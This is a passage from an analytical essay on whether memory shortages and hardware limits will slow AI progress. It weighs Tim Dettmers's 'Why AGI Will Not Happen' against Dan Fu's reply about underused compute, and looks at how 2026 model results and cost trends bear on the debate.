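Higher memory prices can also cause a delay without permanently slowing growth. Memory made up about two-thirds of the cost of AI chip components at the end of 2025. If its price doubled and stayed there, the components would cost 1.67 times as much, and the same budget would buy 60% as many chips. Making up that loss would take about four and a half months if growth were 4 times a year, or two and a half months if it were 12 times. The actual delay would be shorter because chip components are only part of a data centre's cost.

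The assumed gain from algorithms is reasonable but uncertain. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference?*, by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, estimates that the efficiency of running models rises 3- to 10-fold a year, after trying to remove the effects of hardware and competition from falling prices. At 10-fold, a two-year slowdown would delay the hundredfold increase by only three and a half months. But the estimate covers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, and algorithms that make existing abilities cheaper may do less to create new ones.

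A shortage could also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If that progress fell from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 2 for the same two years, the delay would grow from seven months to almost eleven.

### Dettmers's case that hardware rules out AGI

Some researchers expect the slowdown to be permanent. Tim Dettmers, who studies how to run models with fewer bits per number, argued this in his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. As transistors shrink, he wrote, arithmetic takes fewer resources, but a chip still has to bring data from distant memory to its arithmetic units. Designers could easily build a chip that performs 10^19 operations per second, but its memory could not supply data fast enough to make that speed useful.

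In his account, GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Later gains came from features that designers could add only once, including 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, HBM, and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He expected the gains from better designs for whole racks to run out in 2026 or 2027.

Dettmers also argued that each equal step of progress takes exponentially more resources. Better GPUs used to offset this, so developers could make steady progress at a roughly steady cost. Without such gains, costs rise exponentially, and he thought there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

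Parts of this hold up well. In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, computer scientist John Hennessy (2026) also noted that running many operations in parallel can hide memory latency but not a lack of bandwidth. The argument about number formats is also plausible, because weights are probably hard to compress much below four bits.

HBM, however, is a poor example of a feature that helps only once. Its bandwidth per stack has grown 16-fold since 2013, and Dettmers acknowledged that better HBM could still add speed. His 2018 date for the peak is also doubtful, because Dean calculated that arithmetic per dollar doubled between NVIDIA's A100 and H100, both released after 2018.

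A hardware limit would rule out human-level AI only if such AI needed more than the limit allows. Dettmers did not estimate how much memory or arithmetic it needs, so his argument cannot show that it is out of reach. His definition of AGI also includes physical work, and part of his case is that data for training robots costs too much. An AI system that could do every office job but not fold laundry would not qualify. He still considers current AI useful, and wrote in January 2026 that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text.

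### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a researcher at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice president at the AI company Together AI, replied to the December essay a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. Large training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic speed, and running a model often uses less than 10%. Fu also pointed out that developers had trained existing models on old hardware, before clusters with more than 100,000 of the newest chips came into use.

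The training figure leaves room for improvement. Pope's team reached 76% of peak speed when it processed prompts in large batches. If training could do as well, the same chips would do 3.8 times as much work. But this gain would also come only once, and it equals less than a year of growth at 4 times a year.

Low use of a chip's arithmetic capacity during decoding is weaker evidence for Fu's argument, because memory bandwidth causes much of it. Even with a full batch of 37 users, the illustrative chip uses only 4.2% of that capacity. More efficient software cannot use the rest while the chip waits for data, so developers have to change the hardware or the model, for example by shrinking the KV cache. Fu's argument includes such changes, since he calls for designing software and hardware together.

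Software can still raise performance quickly. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) measured how well DeepSeek's V4 model ran from the day of its release and reported significant improvements over the following weeks. In a January 2026 debate, according to The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers still stressed the difficulty of moving data, while Fu stressed the performance that developers leave unused. Both positions can hold for a few years, because better software can produce large gains without changing the physical limit.

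### Did 2026 settle the argument?

Models kept improving while memory was scarce. In May, TrendForce (2026) raised its estimate of the year's memory market from $552 billion to $889 billion. In November, Bogaart and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, a record and higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. Dettmers had wrongly suggested that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau.

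The cost of a given level of performance also continued to fall, because better algorithms and hardware lowered it by more than expensive memory raised it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) had estimated that it fell 5- to 10-fold a year across tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. In October 2026, Epoch AI's Elliot Stewart wrote that such prices were dropping faster for AI than for any earlier transformative technology.

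*The Price of Progress* also found that much of the progress on difficult tests came from models that cost more to run. This fits Dettmers's view that each step forward takes more resources, even though matching last year's abilities keeps getting cheaper. He had also predicted that better research and software could make expensive hardware less valuable, so falling prices alone are not evidence against his view.

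The year was too early to test his main prediction, because he had allowed for growth until 2026 or 2027. Fu's point about old hardware also means the shortage may not have had its full effect. Developers bought many of the chips used for 2026 models before memory prices rose, and yearly contracts delayed the increase for HBM. Models released in 2027 and 2028 will depend more on chips bought at the higher prices.

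Even after the improvement, AI fell short of a human standard in some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November test in which six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tried real tasks from the organisation's research. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. The result doesn't show whether memory, training or something else limited the models.

The first clear effect of scarce hardware may be on who can use the best models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates how much text the world's AI hardware could produce if all of it served a single open model, Kimi K2.6. Its author, Jaime Sevilla, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. He expects the crunch to be worst for agents that work with long contexts, where KV caches take up the most memory. Customers who can afford it would pay more for the best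 models, and everyone else would move to smaller ones. He thinks those smaller models will soon improve enough to match today's best.
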